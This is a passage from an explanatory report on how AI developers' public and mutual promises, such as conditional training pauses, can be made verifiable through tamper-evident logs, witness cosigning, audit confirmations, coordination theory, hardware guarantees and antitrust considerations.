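In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a log of this kind for a keeper nobody trusts. They reported a complete proof of 3,100 bytes for any randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, whereas with a chain the keeper would have had to send 40 million hashes on average. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware handled the signatures. In their slides, they reported more than 8,000 audits a second.

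They insisted that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. If A knows that nobody has kept the December log head, it can rebuild the whole tree with a softer P3 and publish a new head that matches the rebuilt tree. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. In the hypothetical case, B and C would each have to save A's log heads and regularly ask for consistency proofs. They would also have to compare heads, since A could show each of them a different version of the log, known as a split view.

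Crosby and Wallach's log also lets C check that it has received every entry of a certain kind. Suppose A flags P3 and P6 as promises about training. Each hash higher in the tree is flagged if anything below it is, and the hashes cover the flags. When C asks for all the flagged promises, A sends P3 and P6 in full, along with the hashes h4, h5, h1-2 and h7-8, which are all unflagged. C can rebuild the log head from these and confirm that the log contains no other flagged promise. However, A sets the flags, so it could leave an awkward promise unflagged when first logging it.

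The best-known logs of this type belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for checking the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the system to a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates. An intruder who gets a false certificate for A's web address can impersonate A's site. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed receipt that commits it to adding the certificate within a published maximum delay, and periodically signs a new log head. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

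The system doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but the owner can find it and hold the issuer responsible. Zhang (2026) writes in *Right to History* that the system now protects billions of certificates. A log of promises could work similarly. A would watch for promises that someone else had entered in its name, and B would keep the signed receipt for any promise that mattered to it. If the promise wasn't in the log by the deadline, B could show everyone the receipt.

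### Unsigned texts

B, C or a volunteer can hash a copy of A's unsigned post and have the hash time-stamped, without A's help or knowledge. After that, nobody can alter the copy unnoticed or credibly claim that its owner made it up later. But the hash doesn't prove that A wrote the text, since B could invent a promise by A and have that time-stamped too. Similarly, if the volunteer had his list of people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" time-stamped, readers would still have to trust him about the names, though not about the date.

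C therefore still needs the archives, press reports and interviews discussed earlier to establish who wrote the post. A hash can make that evidence easier to collect, because a spokesperson can tie A to every word of a long policy by sending a dozen reporters just 64 letters and digits.

The hash doesn't make the entry true either. A can log "we have stopped all runs above T" while the runs continue, and every proof will still be valid. Crosby and Wallach accept that a client may insert garbage, and their log only prevents anyone from hiding or changing it afterwards.

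Time-stamping works best as a routine. Haber and Stornetta described a company that time-stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time the company learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. An archive or watchdog group could do the same with every AI developer's policy pages, without having to guess which sentence will matter in two years. It should hash a saved copy of each page, since a date or advertisement on the live page may change with every visit and produce a new hash.

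### Contradictory promises

A can cheat without breaking the cryptography. In December it publishes hash commitments to ten promises, each with a different threshold. In March it reveals only the promise that matches what it did. C sees a genuine December hash and a text that matches it.

To prevent this, A and the others can agree on numbered slots before anyone publishes a hash. Slot 1 might be for A's threshold and slot 2 for the date its pause ends, with one hash in each. They could instead allow one entry per month. Haber and Stornetta described the paper equivalent, a laboratory notebook with sewn-in, numbered pages, none of them left blank. A also has to open every slot by an agreed date, and B and C should count an unopened slot against A. If A puts two hashes in the same slot, anyone who sees both knows that A cheated.

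The agreement should also stop A from using a Merkle tree to commit to contradictory promises. A could build a tree over eight such promises and put only its top hash in the slot. This would satisfy the single-entry rule, but A could later produce an inclusion proof for any of the eight. To prevent this, C should accept only a random number and a complete text that together hash directly to the value in the slot.

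### Missing promises

A promise that A never entered in its log is harder to detect, because inclusion and consistency proofs cover only logged entries. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could hash every document it creates, list the hashes in a daily log and time-stamp the log each evening. An investigator could then tell if the company had destroyed a listed document, but would learn nothing about a document that was never listed.

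A can make omissions somewhat harder by publishing its log head at fixed intervals, such as every Monday at noon, even if it has added nothing. A then cannot add a promise to an earlier week, because everyone already has that week's log head. Others will also notice immediately if A misses a Monday. If A published a log head only when it had something to enter, C could not tell a month with nothing to enter from a month in which A had stopped keeping the log.

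A fixed schedule is also more private. A new log head published on the evening of a rival's product launch would suggest that A had just made a decision about the launch. The log's size can also reveal information, but A can disguise the size by adding hashes of random strings.

None of this forces A to log an embarrassing promise. A can publish a log head on time every Monday and still leave the promise out. For public promises, A could declare that its log contains everything on its policy pages, so that C can compare the two. B could refuse to rely on a private promise until A sends an inclusion proof. B would then find out about an omission within days, while it can still change its plans. If A makes a promise only to its own staff, outsiders may never know that anything is missing.

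### Logs of AI models and agent runs

Most recent work of this kind on AI concerns models and their actions, not their developers' promises. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, so that developers can sign the models they publish. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that typically lasts only ten minutes. It signs the model's hash with a fresh key, enters the signature in Sigstore's public log and receives an inclusion proof. It can then discard the key, so it doesn't have to guard a secret for years. However, an intruder who takes over the developer's account can also sign models, and the developer will notice only if it monitors the log.

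Nearly all the time needed to sign a model goes into hashing its files. The files of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time of the tests, total about 2,276 gigabytes and took 32 minutes to hash and sign on a powerful machine. The signature and log entry accounted for 0.6 seconds of that. A 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds in total.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also proposed that a developer hash its training data so that it can later prove whether a particular item was in the set. They hash each item with a random number, as in a hash commitment, so that a proof doesn't reveal neighbouring items. Building the hash structure for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. But a developer could hash one set of data and train on another, a problem the researchers largely left to future work.

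The signing tool was released as an open-source library, and in May 2025 its developers were working with Kaggle, a site that hosts models, to build it into the site. The training data scheme was only a design with benchmarks, although its benchmarks used code from a registry developed for WhatsApp. Hugging Face, another model site, already offered a simpler form of signing, but publishers had used it for fewer than 2% of the models there.

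Other projects log the actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Zhang's program, PunkGo, records each action on a user's own computer in a Merkle tree. It handled about 400 actions a second, and an inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes (14 hashes). PunkGo is a proof of concept that protects the log against the agent, but not against someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. An AI developer has that control over its own machines, so outsiders would need copies of the log heads before they could rely on a log it kept this way.

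*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a more elaborate experimental system that seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted time-stamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In tests, the system detected all three kinds of tampering. It captured every expected model call and every tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, but its overall completeness score across ten scenarios was 0.652 out of 1 because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. Anyone who holds the signing key can also seal a false record, and no later check will reveal that it is false. The system doesn't protect runs that never reach the log.

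Having somebody else make the record can reduce omissions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a 2026 proposal called Notarized Agents, in which the outside services an agent calls sign receipts for those calls and publish them, encrypted, in a log. The agent's operator then cannot leave out a call that the service has already recorded. But a large training run inside a developer's own data centre may involve no outside service to issue a receipt.

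## Detecting that readers were shown different versions

Developer A can publish a log head every Monday, supply every proof its readers ask for, and still promise B and C different things by keeping a separate log for each. Consistency proofs show that later versions of a log extend earlier ones, but they don't rule out a second log.

Suppose A's log has four entries in December, and B and C both hold its head. In January A writes two versions of the fifth entry, P5, which promises to hold training runs above T, and P5′, which has 2T instead. It adds one to the copy it serves to B and the other to the copy it serves to C:

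```
                     P5  (T)  -- P6 -- P7    shown to B
P1 -- P2 -- P3 -- P4
                     P5' (2T) -- P6 -- P7    shown to C
```

B asks for a consistency proof from the December head and gets a valid one, because its copy extends the first four entries, as does C's. A can add the same later entries to both copies. B and C each check only what A sends them, so neither can discover this split view alone.

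A may not be responsible for the different versions. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who steals a log's secret key can show a false log to chosen victims without the operator knowing.

### Fork consistency

Once A has split its log, it can never merge the two versions. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, relied on this to protect files that a group keeps on a server it doesn't trust.

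In the simplest version of their system, the server stores a history of all users' operations. When reading or changing a file, each user checks that the history includes their own previous operation, then signs the new operation together with the whole history before it. Suppose the server hides Ann's latest change from Ben, and Ben signs a history without it. Ann will then accept only histories that include her change, while Ben will accept only continuations of the history he signed, which lacks it. The server cannot show either of them any new operation by the other without exposing the omission.

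*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) named this property fork consistency. If the server delays showing one user even a single change by another, the two can never see each other's changes again. Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest form of integrity possible without a trusted party online.

A's log has the same property, although only A writes to it. Every head that A issues after the split covers either P5 or P5′. A head consistent with both would require two different texts with the same hash, which A cannot find. A therefore has to keep B and C from comparing heads for as long as they go on checking, because a single comparison will expose the split, even a year later.

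Li and colleagues also proposed a way to limit how long a split can go unnoticed. A "time stamp box" would update one file on the server every five seconds. Any users who see the latest update know that the server could have started showing them different versions only within the last five seconds.

### Comparing log heads directly

The simplest way for B and C to compare versions is to tell each other the head they hold and the number of entries it covers. A head is short enough to read out over the phone.

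B and C may hold heads from different times. If B's covers seven entries and C's covers five, the hashes will differ even if A is honest. B and C can ask A for a consistency proof between the two heads. Since a developer's log of promises is short, B can also keep all the entries and compute the five-entry head itself.

Readers can detect the split without an outside witness, but only if there is an honest reader on each side and a channel between them that A doesn't control. If B is colluding with A, B will confirm whatever head C reads out, and C will need to find an honest reader who received B's version. If C is offline for a month, the split lasts a month longer, but the evidence doesn't expire.

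The designers of Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates, wanted readers to compare heads in this way, which they called gossip. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes, they left the mechanism to future work. Gossip is hard to arrange among millions of browsers, partly because it can reveal which sites people visit. A few AI developers who already know each other should find it much easier.

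### Witnesses that countersign each head

Syta and colleagues proposed having witnesses, independent parties that countersign log heads, check each head before any reader accepts it:

1. A signs its new head and sends it to every witness, with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness saw.
2. Each witness checks the proof, countersigns the new head and stores it.
3. A publishes the head with the countersignatures.
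4. C accepts the head only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

C can check the countersignatures without contacting anyone, which helps if an attacker controls its internet connection. The witnesses only need to see hashes, so A's private promises stay private.

If at most *f* witnesses are corrupt, *f* + 1 countersignatures guarantee that at least one honest witness saw the head, but they don't rule out a split. Suppose one of four witnesses is corrupt and C requires two countersignatures. A can get the corrupt witness and one honest witness to sign the log containing T, and the corrupt witness and a different honest witness to sign the log containing 2T. Each honest witness sees a single, consistent log.

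If C and the other readers require three countersignatures, this no longer works. Any two groups of three out of the four witnesses share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and will refuse to sign the second log. In general, Syta and colleagues recommend at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses, with 2*f* + 1 countersignatures on every head.

This is the same 3*m* + 1 that the Byzantine generals needed when their messages were unsigned. Witnesses do sign, but up to *f* of them may be offline or refuse, so A cannot count on getting every countersignature. If C required every countersignature, one honest witness would be enough to prevent a split, but any witness could block A's log by going offline.

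Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord could use the other five as witnesses to its log. If every reader required countersignatures from four of the five, a company could show readers different versions only if three witnesses colluded, and the log would keep working with one witness offline.

In the design by Syta and colleagues, the log's operator chooses the witnesses. C should insist on a say in the choice, because otherwise A could invent as many fake witnesses as it needed. For the same reason, the group cannot be open to everyone. If some witnesses are offline, A can proceed without them. The combined signature lists who was missing, and C decides whether the rest are enough.

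Combining the signatures is necessary only for large groups. The prototype, CoSi, collected countersignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and merged them into one signature, which is less than 100 bytes when nearly everyone signs. With a few dozen witnesses, A could attach the signatures separately.

Even with honest witnesses, A can mislead C by sending it old heads. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a project that builds such logs, describes the attack. The witnesses might have countersigned six heads, while A has shown C only the first three. Those three are genuine, but C won't find an entry that A added later, such as one withdrawing its promise. To prevent this, witnesses can date their countersignatures, and C can reject any head without recent ones. The programmer Filippo Valsorda left this check out of his own log at first and later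 added it in about 15 lines of code (*Building a Transparent Keyserver*).

### Entering each other's heads

If A, B and C each keep a log, they can also protect one another's history. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes how. Each party regularly sends the others its signed head, with a proof that this head extends the last one they received. The others enter the new head in their own logs and return a receipt proving they did so.

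In the table below, A1 is A's head at the end of round 1, B2 is B's head at the end of round 2, and so on. Each head also covers everything the same developer logged earlier.

| Round | A's head | B's head | C's head | A's entries now fixed in the other logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | None |
| 2 | A2, which covers B1 and C1 | B2, which covers A1 and C1 | C2, which covers A1 and B1 | Round 1 |
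| 3 | A3, which covers B2 and C2 | B3, which covers A2 and C2 | C3, which covers A2 and B2 | Rounds 1 and 2 |

Suppose that after round 3, A wants to soften a promise it logged in round 1. The edited log would no longer produce A1, which both B and C have entered in their logs. B might agree to help by replacing A1 in its log, but this would change B2, which C entered in round 3. C also has its own copy of A1. As long as either B or C is honest and keeps its log, A cannot change anything from the first two rounds unnoticed. The same will be true of A's round 3 entries once B and C enter A3 in round 4.

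The three logs also establish an order of events without a shared clock. B2 covers A1 and A3 covers B2, so A's round 1 entries are older than B2, which is older than A3. If C is offline for a round, it can enter A's next head instead, but it will date A's entries less precisely. If A deletes its whole log in April, B and C still have the heads, and anyone who saved a promise with its inclusion proof can show that the promise was in the log.

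A can still create a split. In round 2 it sends A2 to B and a different head, A2′, to C. Both extend A1, so B and C accept them. B then sends C its own head, B3, which covers A2, but B3 is only a hash, so C cannot tell from it which version B received.

Maniatis and Baker recognised this weakness and planned to fix it by having everyone forward the signed heads they receive. B would send A2 along with B3, and C would see at once that it doesn't match A2′. Like a direct comparison, this requires an honest party on each side of the split. Even without forwarding, both versions remain in logs that A doesn't control, so anyone who later opens both logs can find them.

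Exchanging heads takes little computing power. Maniatis and Baker estimated that a few hundred services could do so every ten minutes using 2–8% of the capacity of a PC of the time.

### From detecting a split to proving it

B and C can prove a split to outsiders if A signed the heads. *tlog checkpoint*, an open specification for signed log heads, forbids a log from signing two heads that no consistency proof can connect. If A signed two different heads for a log of five entries, B and C can give both to a reporter, a regulator or D. Anyone with A's public key can check the signatures and see the contradiction without trusting B or C. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, B and C should also supply the entries of the longer log, so that an outsider can recompute its head at the shorter length and compare that with the shorter log's signed head.

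A could still blame a stolen key, or an engineer who restored the server from an old backup. Either explanation may be true, but A would have to give it publicly, and B and C would have good reason to stop relying on the log in the meantime. The signatures also don't determine which promise A has to keep, so the developers should agree on a rule in advance, such as holding A to the stricter version.

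If the heads are unsigned, B and C learn that something is wrong but cannot show an outsider who is lying. A may have sent both heads, or B or C may have invented one. The secure connection to A's website doesn't help, because B could have forged its saved copy of the page.

The same is true if A has no log and shows B and C different versions of a web page. B and C can compare hashes of the promise's text, but a mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a correction A made between their visits.

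B and C should therefore ask A to sign its log heads even if it won't sign its posts. One signature a week is enough, because each head covers every entry in the log.

### Witnesses in use

Most transparency logs now in use record software and encryption keys. The Go Checksum Database, for example, lists the hash of every package version that Google's download service for the Go programming language has handled. According to Valsorda, the standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each package it fetches. Apple, WhatsApp and Signal use related systems for their users' keys.

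Newer logs increasingly rely on witnesses to prevent split views. The open specification *tlog witness* defines how a log and its witnesses communicate, and each witness needs to store only the latest head it verified. Under a companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, readers check for a quorum of countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof. Sigsum has released tools with a built-in list of production logs and witnesses, so users don't have to assemble their own.

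Some witnesses are still test systems. In spring 2026, transparency.dev listed test witnesses run by a Google team that was still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that an outage won't page anyone. A developer relying on a few such witnesses should expect some to be offline occasionally.

Logs for AI agents are at a similar stage. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric uses witness countersigning for its records of agent runs. Zhang lists split views as a threat to PunkGo, which logs agents' actions on a user's own computer, but hasn't yet implemented the outside comparison of log heads that would expose them.

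*CLL* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, is closer to developer A's situation. In it, the party that writes the entries also runs the log and signs the heads, while outside witnesses check each head against earlier ones and keep or countersign it. A developer could set up a log of promises this way without waiting for the proposal to become a standard. To have existing witnesses cover the log, it could apply through witness-network.org, a registry that the Google and Geomys witnesses both use. The witnesses would not read the promises, so B and C would still have to.

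## Confirming a promise in both directions

Developers A and B can each sign and log a promise to pause their large training runs if the other does the same, and witnesses can make sure that everyone sees the same text. Both may still keep training, because each will pause only if it is sure that the other will. A therefore also needs to know that B has received its assurance. If B confirms receipt, it will want to know that the confirmation arrived.

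### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and waits for an acknowledgement, because General B won't attack if the message didn't arrive. B sends the acknowledgement but knows that A won't attack without receiving it, so B waits for confirmation that it arrived.

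No number of acknowledgements can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange of messages did, and take the shortest one. The general who sent its last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The generals could therefore drop that message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the shortest exchange. An exchange with no messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the plan.

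The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. If E(φ) means that everyone knows the fact φ, then E(E(φ)) means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and φ is common knowledge if every statement in this endless series is true:

C(φ) = E(φ) and E(E(φ)) and E(E(E(φ))) and …

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, so the generals never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that when any message may get lost, messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge anyway. People who share a clock have common knowledge of the time without exchanging messages, but they cannot learn from the clock that B has agreed to pause.

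### How sure A has to be

A can reasonably pause without being certain about B. Suppose that pausing together is worth 1 to A, pausing alone costs it 4, and carrying on is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that B will pause, A can expect pausing to be worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

A's expected gain from pausing is positive when *p*, the probability that B also pauses, is above 80%. In general, the threshold is L/(G + L), where G is the gain from pausing together and L is the loss from pausing alone. If A lost 9 instead of 4 by pausing alone, A would have to be more than 90% sure that B would pause.

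*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a very large number of acknowledgements may not take A past 80%. The example below adapts the account of Rubinstein's game in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996).

Developer A tests its models for a dangerous capability and has an 80% chance of finding one. Only A sees the results. If A finds nothing, there is no reason to pause, and either developer loses 4 by pausing. If A finds the capability, its computer automatically emails B's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred.

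1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either A found nothing (20%), or A found the capability and its notice got lost (80% × 1% = 0.8%). B is therefore 96% sure that there is no reason to pause, and carries on.
2. Suppose A found the capability but has no confirmation. Either its notice got lost (1%), or the notice arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% × 1% = 0.99%). It is slightly more likely that the notice got lost, in which case B carries on. A is therefore less than 50% sure that B will pause, and carries on too.
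3. Suppose B has the notice and has confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, B's confirmation probably never reached A. A would then carry on, so B does as well.

The same argument applies to every further message. After a hundred confirmations, both developers know about the danger and each knows that the other knows, but neither pauses.

Morris and Shin point out that the problem disappears if the parties can be relied on to follow a rule. If A always paused when it found the capability and B always paused when it got the notice, they would pause together 99% of the time that A found it. The rule fails only because A is free to reconsider when no confirmation comes.

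A and B could also agree to exchange only one notice and one confirmation. A would pause on receiving the confirmation, and B would pause after sending it, because B could be 99% sure it would arrive. B can accept the remaining 1% risk of pausing alone. Because that risk remains, this doesn't contradict Halpern and Moses. More acknowledgements would only give both developers more occasions to doubt each other.

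Real developers can also telephone each other, so lost emails are a fairly small part of their difficulty. A is more likely to wonder whether B's board has really approved the pause, or whether B's lawyers will stop it. These doubts can undo an agreement just as lost emails can, and more reliable email won't remove them.

### Announcements and start dates

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet described a weaker condition than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely to be true, everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. According to Morris and Shin, players who could coordinate with common knowledge can also coordinate nearly always with common *p*-belief, if *p* is close enough to 1, but they cannot coordinate without it. In the example, 80% is close enough. The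 emails never produce common 80%-belief, because whoever sent the last one is less than 50% sure that it arrived.

A public announcement can create common knowledge in one step. Halpern and Moses explain why with a puzzle about two children, Alice and Bob, who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was the muddy one. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes.

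Alice and Bob each already knew that at least one of them was muddy before their father said so. His statement helped because each saw the other hear it. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing useful. Similarly, A should make its promise once, in front of B and C together, instead of assuring each in private.

Everyone should attend the same meeting. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on Rubinstein's game, found that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. If they can't all meet, a mediator can send everyone the same notice instead. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that two players can coordinate this way if messages rarely fail. In the example, a developer that received the mediator's notice would be 99% sure that the other had too. The notice would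 be enough for A and B to coordinate even if nearly 20% of notices got lost.

The notice should state when it was sent. Suppose A sends an undated notice at noon on Monday, and it arrives either at once or exactly a day later. A can be sure by noon on Tuesday that B has it. But B doesn't know when A sent it, so B must wait a day after receiving it to be sure that A knows this. A therefore has to wait until Wednesday to know that B is sure. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another day, so the notice never becomes common knowledge. If A writes "sent at noon on Monday" on the notice and both trust their clocks, it becomes common knowledge by noon on Tuesday.

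This works only if delivery within a day is certain, so the pause should start well after the last notice could arrive. Halpern and Moses also describe a weaker form of common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval of each other. This is enough when the parties only have to act within that interval of each other, as in a two-month pause, where it hardly matters if B starts an afternoon late. It would not be enough for the generals, who have to attack at the same moment.

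### Promises that take effect together

Even if every message arrives, A and B may each wait for the other to pause first, as the wording of their original posts allowed. They can avoid this by making the condition something that each party publishes:

> We will hold training runs above size T from 1 January to 1 March if A, B and C have all published this same promise by 15 December. If they have not, this promise lapses.

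Under this wording, no developer has to pause first. The promise binds all three developers once the last of the three texts appears, and anyone can see that it does. If they keep entangled logs, in which each records the others' log heads, they can also lock all three texts into one another's logs before the pause begins.

The disadvantage is that one holdout can release everyone else from the commitment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Developers could require fewer participants, such as four of the six largest companies, but those four would then have to accept that the other two may go on training.

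AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' promises, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be good if every developer took them but costly and ineffective for one developer alone. It also recommends that the developer explain how the others could give it the assurance it needs. This advice applies to Anthropic's statement of June 2026, which depends on other developers pausing verifiably.

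The threshold T should probably be a fixed number. Morris and Shin consider a game in which players choose from a continuous range, want to match each other, and would all do best if their choices varied with circumstances. With common knowledge of the circumstances, they can always choose the best option. With common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose the same option whatever the circumstances. Developers aren't playing exactly this game, but the result suggests that they would find it harder to coordinate on "any run that current evidence shows to be dangerous" than on a fixed amount of computing.

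### Asking the other side

C may hear about an agreement only from A. Auditors check this kind of claim through external confirmation, a procedure set out in International Standard on Auditing 505. If a company says that a customer owes it a million pounds, the auditor writes to the customer to check. The auditor decides what to ask and sends the letter, and the customer replies directly to the auditor, so the company cannot change the question or intercept the answer.

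Auditors treat silence differently depending on the type of request. A *positive* request asks the customer to reply whether or not it agrees. If the customer doesn't reply, the auditor has learned nothing and has to send a reminder or look for other evidence, such as a later payment. A *negative* request asks the customer to reply only if it disagrees. Silence then supports the company's figure, but only weakly, because the customer may never have opened the letter. The standard lets auditors rely on negative requests alone only in narrow circumstances, such as when there are many small, similar balances and the auditors expect very few errors.

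AI developers make few promises to each other, and each one matters a great deal, so C should send positive requests and treat silence as a no. It should write to B at an address that A did not supply. It should leave the terms blank and ask, "Which training runs will you hold, between which dates, and what do you expect A to do in return?", because people sometimes sign a filled-in letter without checking it. A blank form takes more work to complete and may get fewer replies, but that is a minor problem with only two developers to chase. C then sends A the same form. If A writes T and B writes 2T, C finds the disagreement before the pause starts.

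Matching answers are good evidence that A and B have the same agreement in mind, unless the two have colluded to mislead C.

For centuries, the English Exchequer recorded payments by cutting notches across a stick and splitting it lengthwise, so that each side held half of the "split tally". Scribes made indentures by writing a contract twice on one sheet of parchment and cutting the copies apart along a wavy line. In both cases, if one party changed its part, the two would no longer match. Two developers can get the same protection if both sign the hash of one text and each keeps a copy of the text with both signatures.

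### A scheme for notifying and pausing

A and B could agree all of this in advance for a pause with a known start date. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme for pauses that start whenever someone finds a dangerous capability:

1. Developers or outside bodies test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
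3. The other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who sends the notices and who checks the pause.

| Version | Who notifies the other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
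|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They thought that the mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Every developer would sign a contract with the same auditor, let it test their models, and pause whenever it reported a failure at any developer. Like the mediator in the email game, the auditor could also notify all the developers at the same time, so none would have to wait for a rival's confirmation.

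Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that a single auditor would have a lot of power. A pause might cost a developer billions of dollars, so developers would accept the auditor's judgement only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were fairly objective, and their main competitors had signed up too. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, now called METR.

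It may also be impossible to limit auditing to one firm. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market, and a developer could move to whichever was most lenient. An auditor whose findings had stopped a client's product launch might also be sued. Alaga and Schuett considered a version with several auditors, in which a failure reported by any of them would trigger a pause. They noted that the auditors would struggle to agree on a danger threshold, and that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

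Under the pausing agreement, a developer could pay the penalty and go on training, because in many legal systems it is difficult to force a company to do what a contract says. The most basic gap, which affects every version, is that Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause and which models count as "similar." B could receive the notice, confirm it, and sincerely conclude that none of its own models was similar enough to require a pause.

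### Promises held in hardware

A later proposal would leave developers less room to reconsider. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggested sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases, each with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chips do. An owner could commit its chips to a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, for a fixed period. Even the owner could not cancel the rule early, and other developers could use proof from the chips to verify that it was in place. A and B could each agree to set the rule if the other did.

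When a rule has an end date, B may not know until the last day whether A intends to continue. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each party promise to renew the rule some time before it expires. If A's and B's chips are locked until 1 March and both have promised to renew by 1 February, a missed renewal gives the other developer a month's warning.

The condition "only if B does the same" is hard to program into the chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that the parties take turns instead, each locking a few more of its chips after the other has done so. This also lowers the risk of going first. Suppose A starts with a tenth of its chips and its possible loss shrinks in proportion, from 4 to 0.4. If A can reliably tell from B's response whether B will lock all of its chips, A needs to be only about 29% sure that B will do so before starting (0.4/1.4), compared with 80% for locking everything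 at once.

These chips were a proposal when Petrie and colleagues wrote, and they expected early versions to compromise on security. The rule would also cover only chips that have the device, so B could lock all of those and train on ordinary chips elsewhere.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, carefully confirming a pause may create a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

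The lawyer Nicholas Felstead describes the difficulty in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). To work, a pause needs firm commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating, but these also prove that the competitors had an agreement and show its terms. If A and B sign one text, fill in C's forms and acknowledge each other's notices, they will have produced most of the evidence a plaintiff needs.

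The US government might decide not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could. Felstead expects the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages to deter companies, even if courts would allow some forms of cooperation.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) assessed the antitrust risk of the four versions of pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. He saw little risk in voluntary pausing but considerable risk in a pausing agreement. He considered the mutual auditor easier to defend, but thought the developers' separate contracts with the auditor might still look like a joint restriction on output, because one developer's failed test would stop another developer's work.

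### Legal ways to pause together

Developers may not need an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and courts have held that competitors do not make one by merely watching and matching each other's behaviour. If companies can legally follow a rival's price rise, they can probably follow its pause too. One developer could announce a short pause on its own, and another could read about it and independently decide to do the same.

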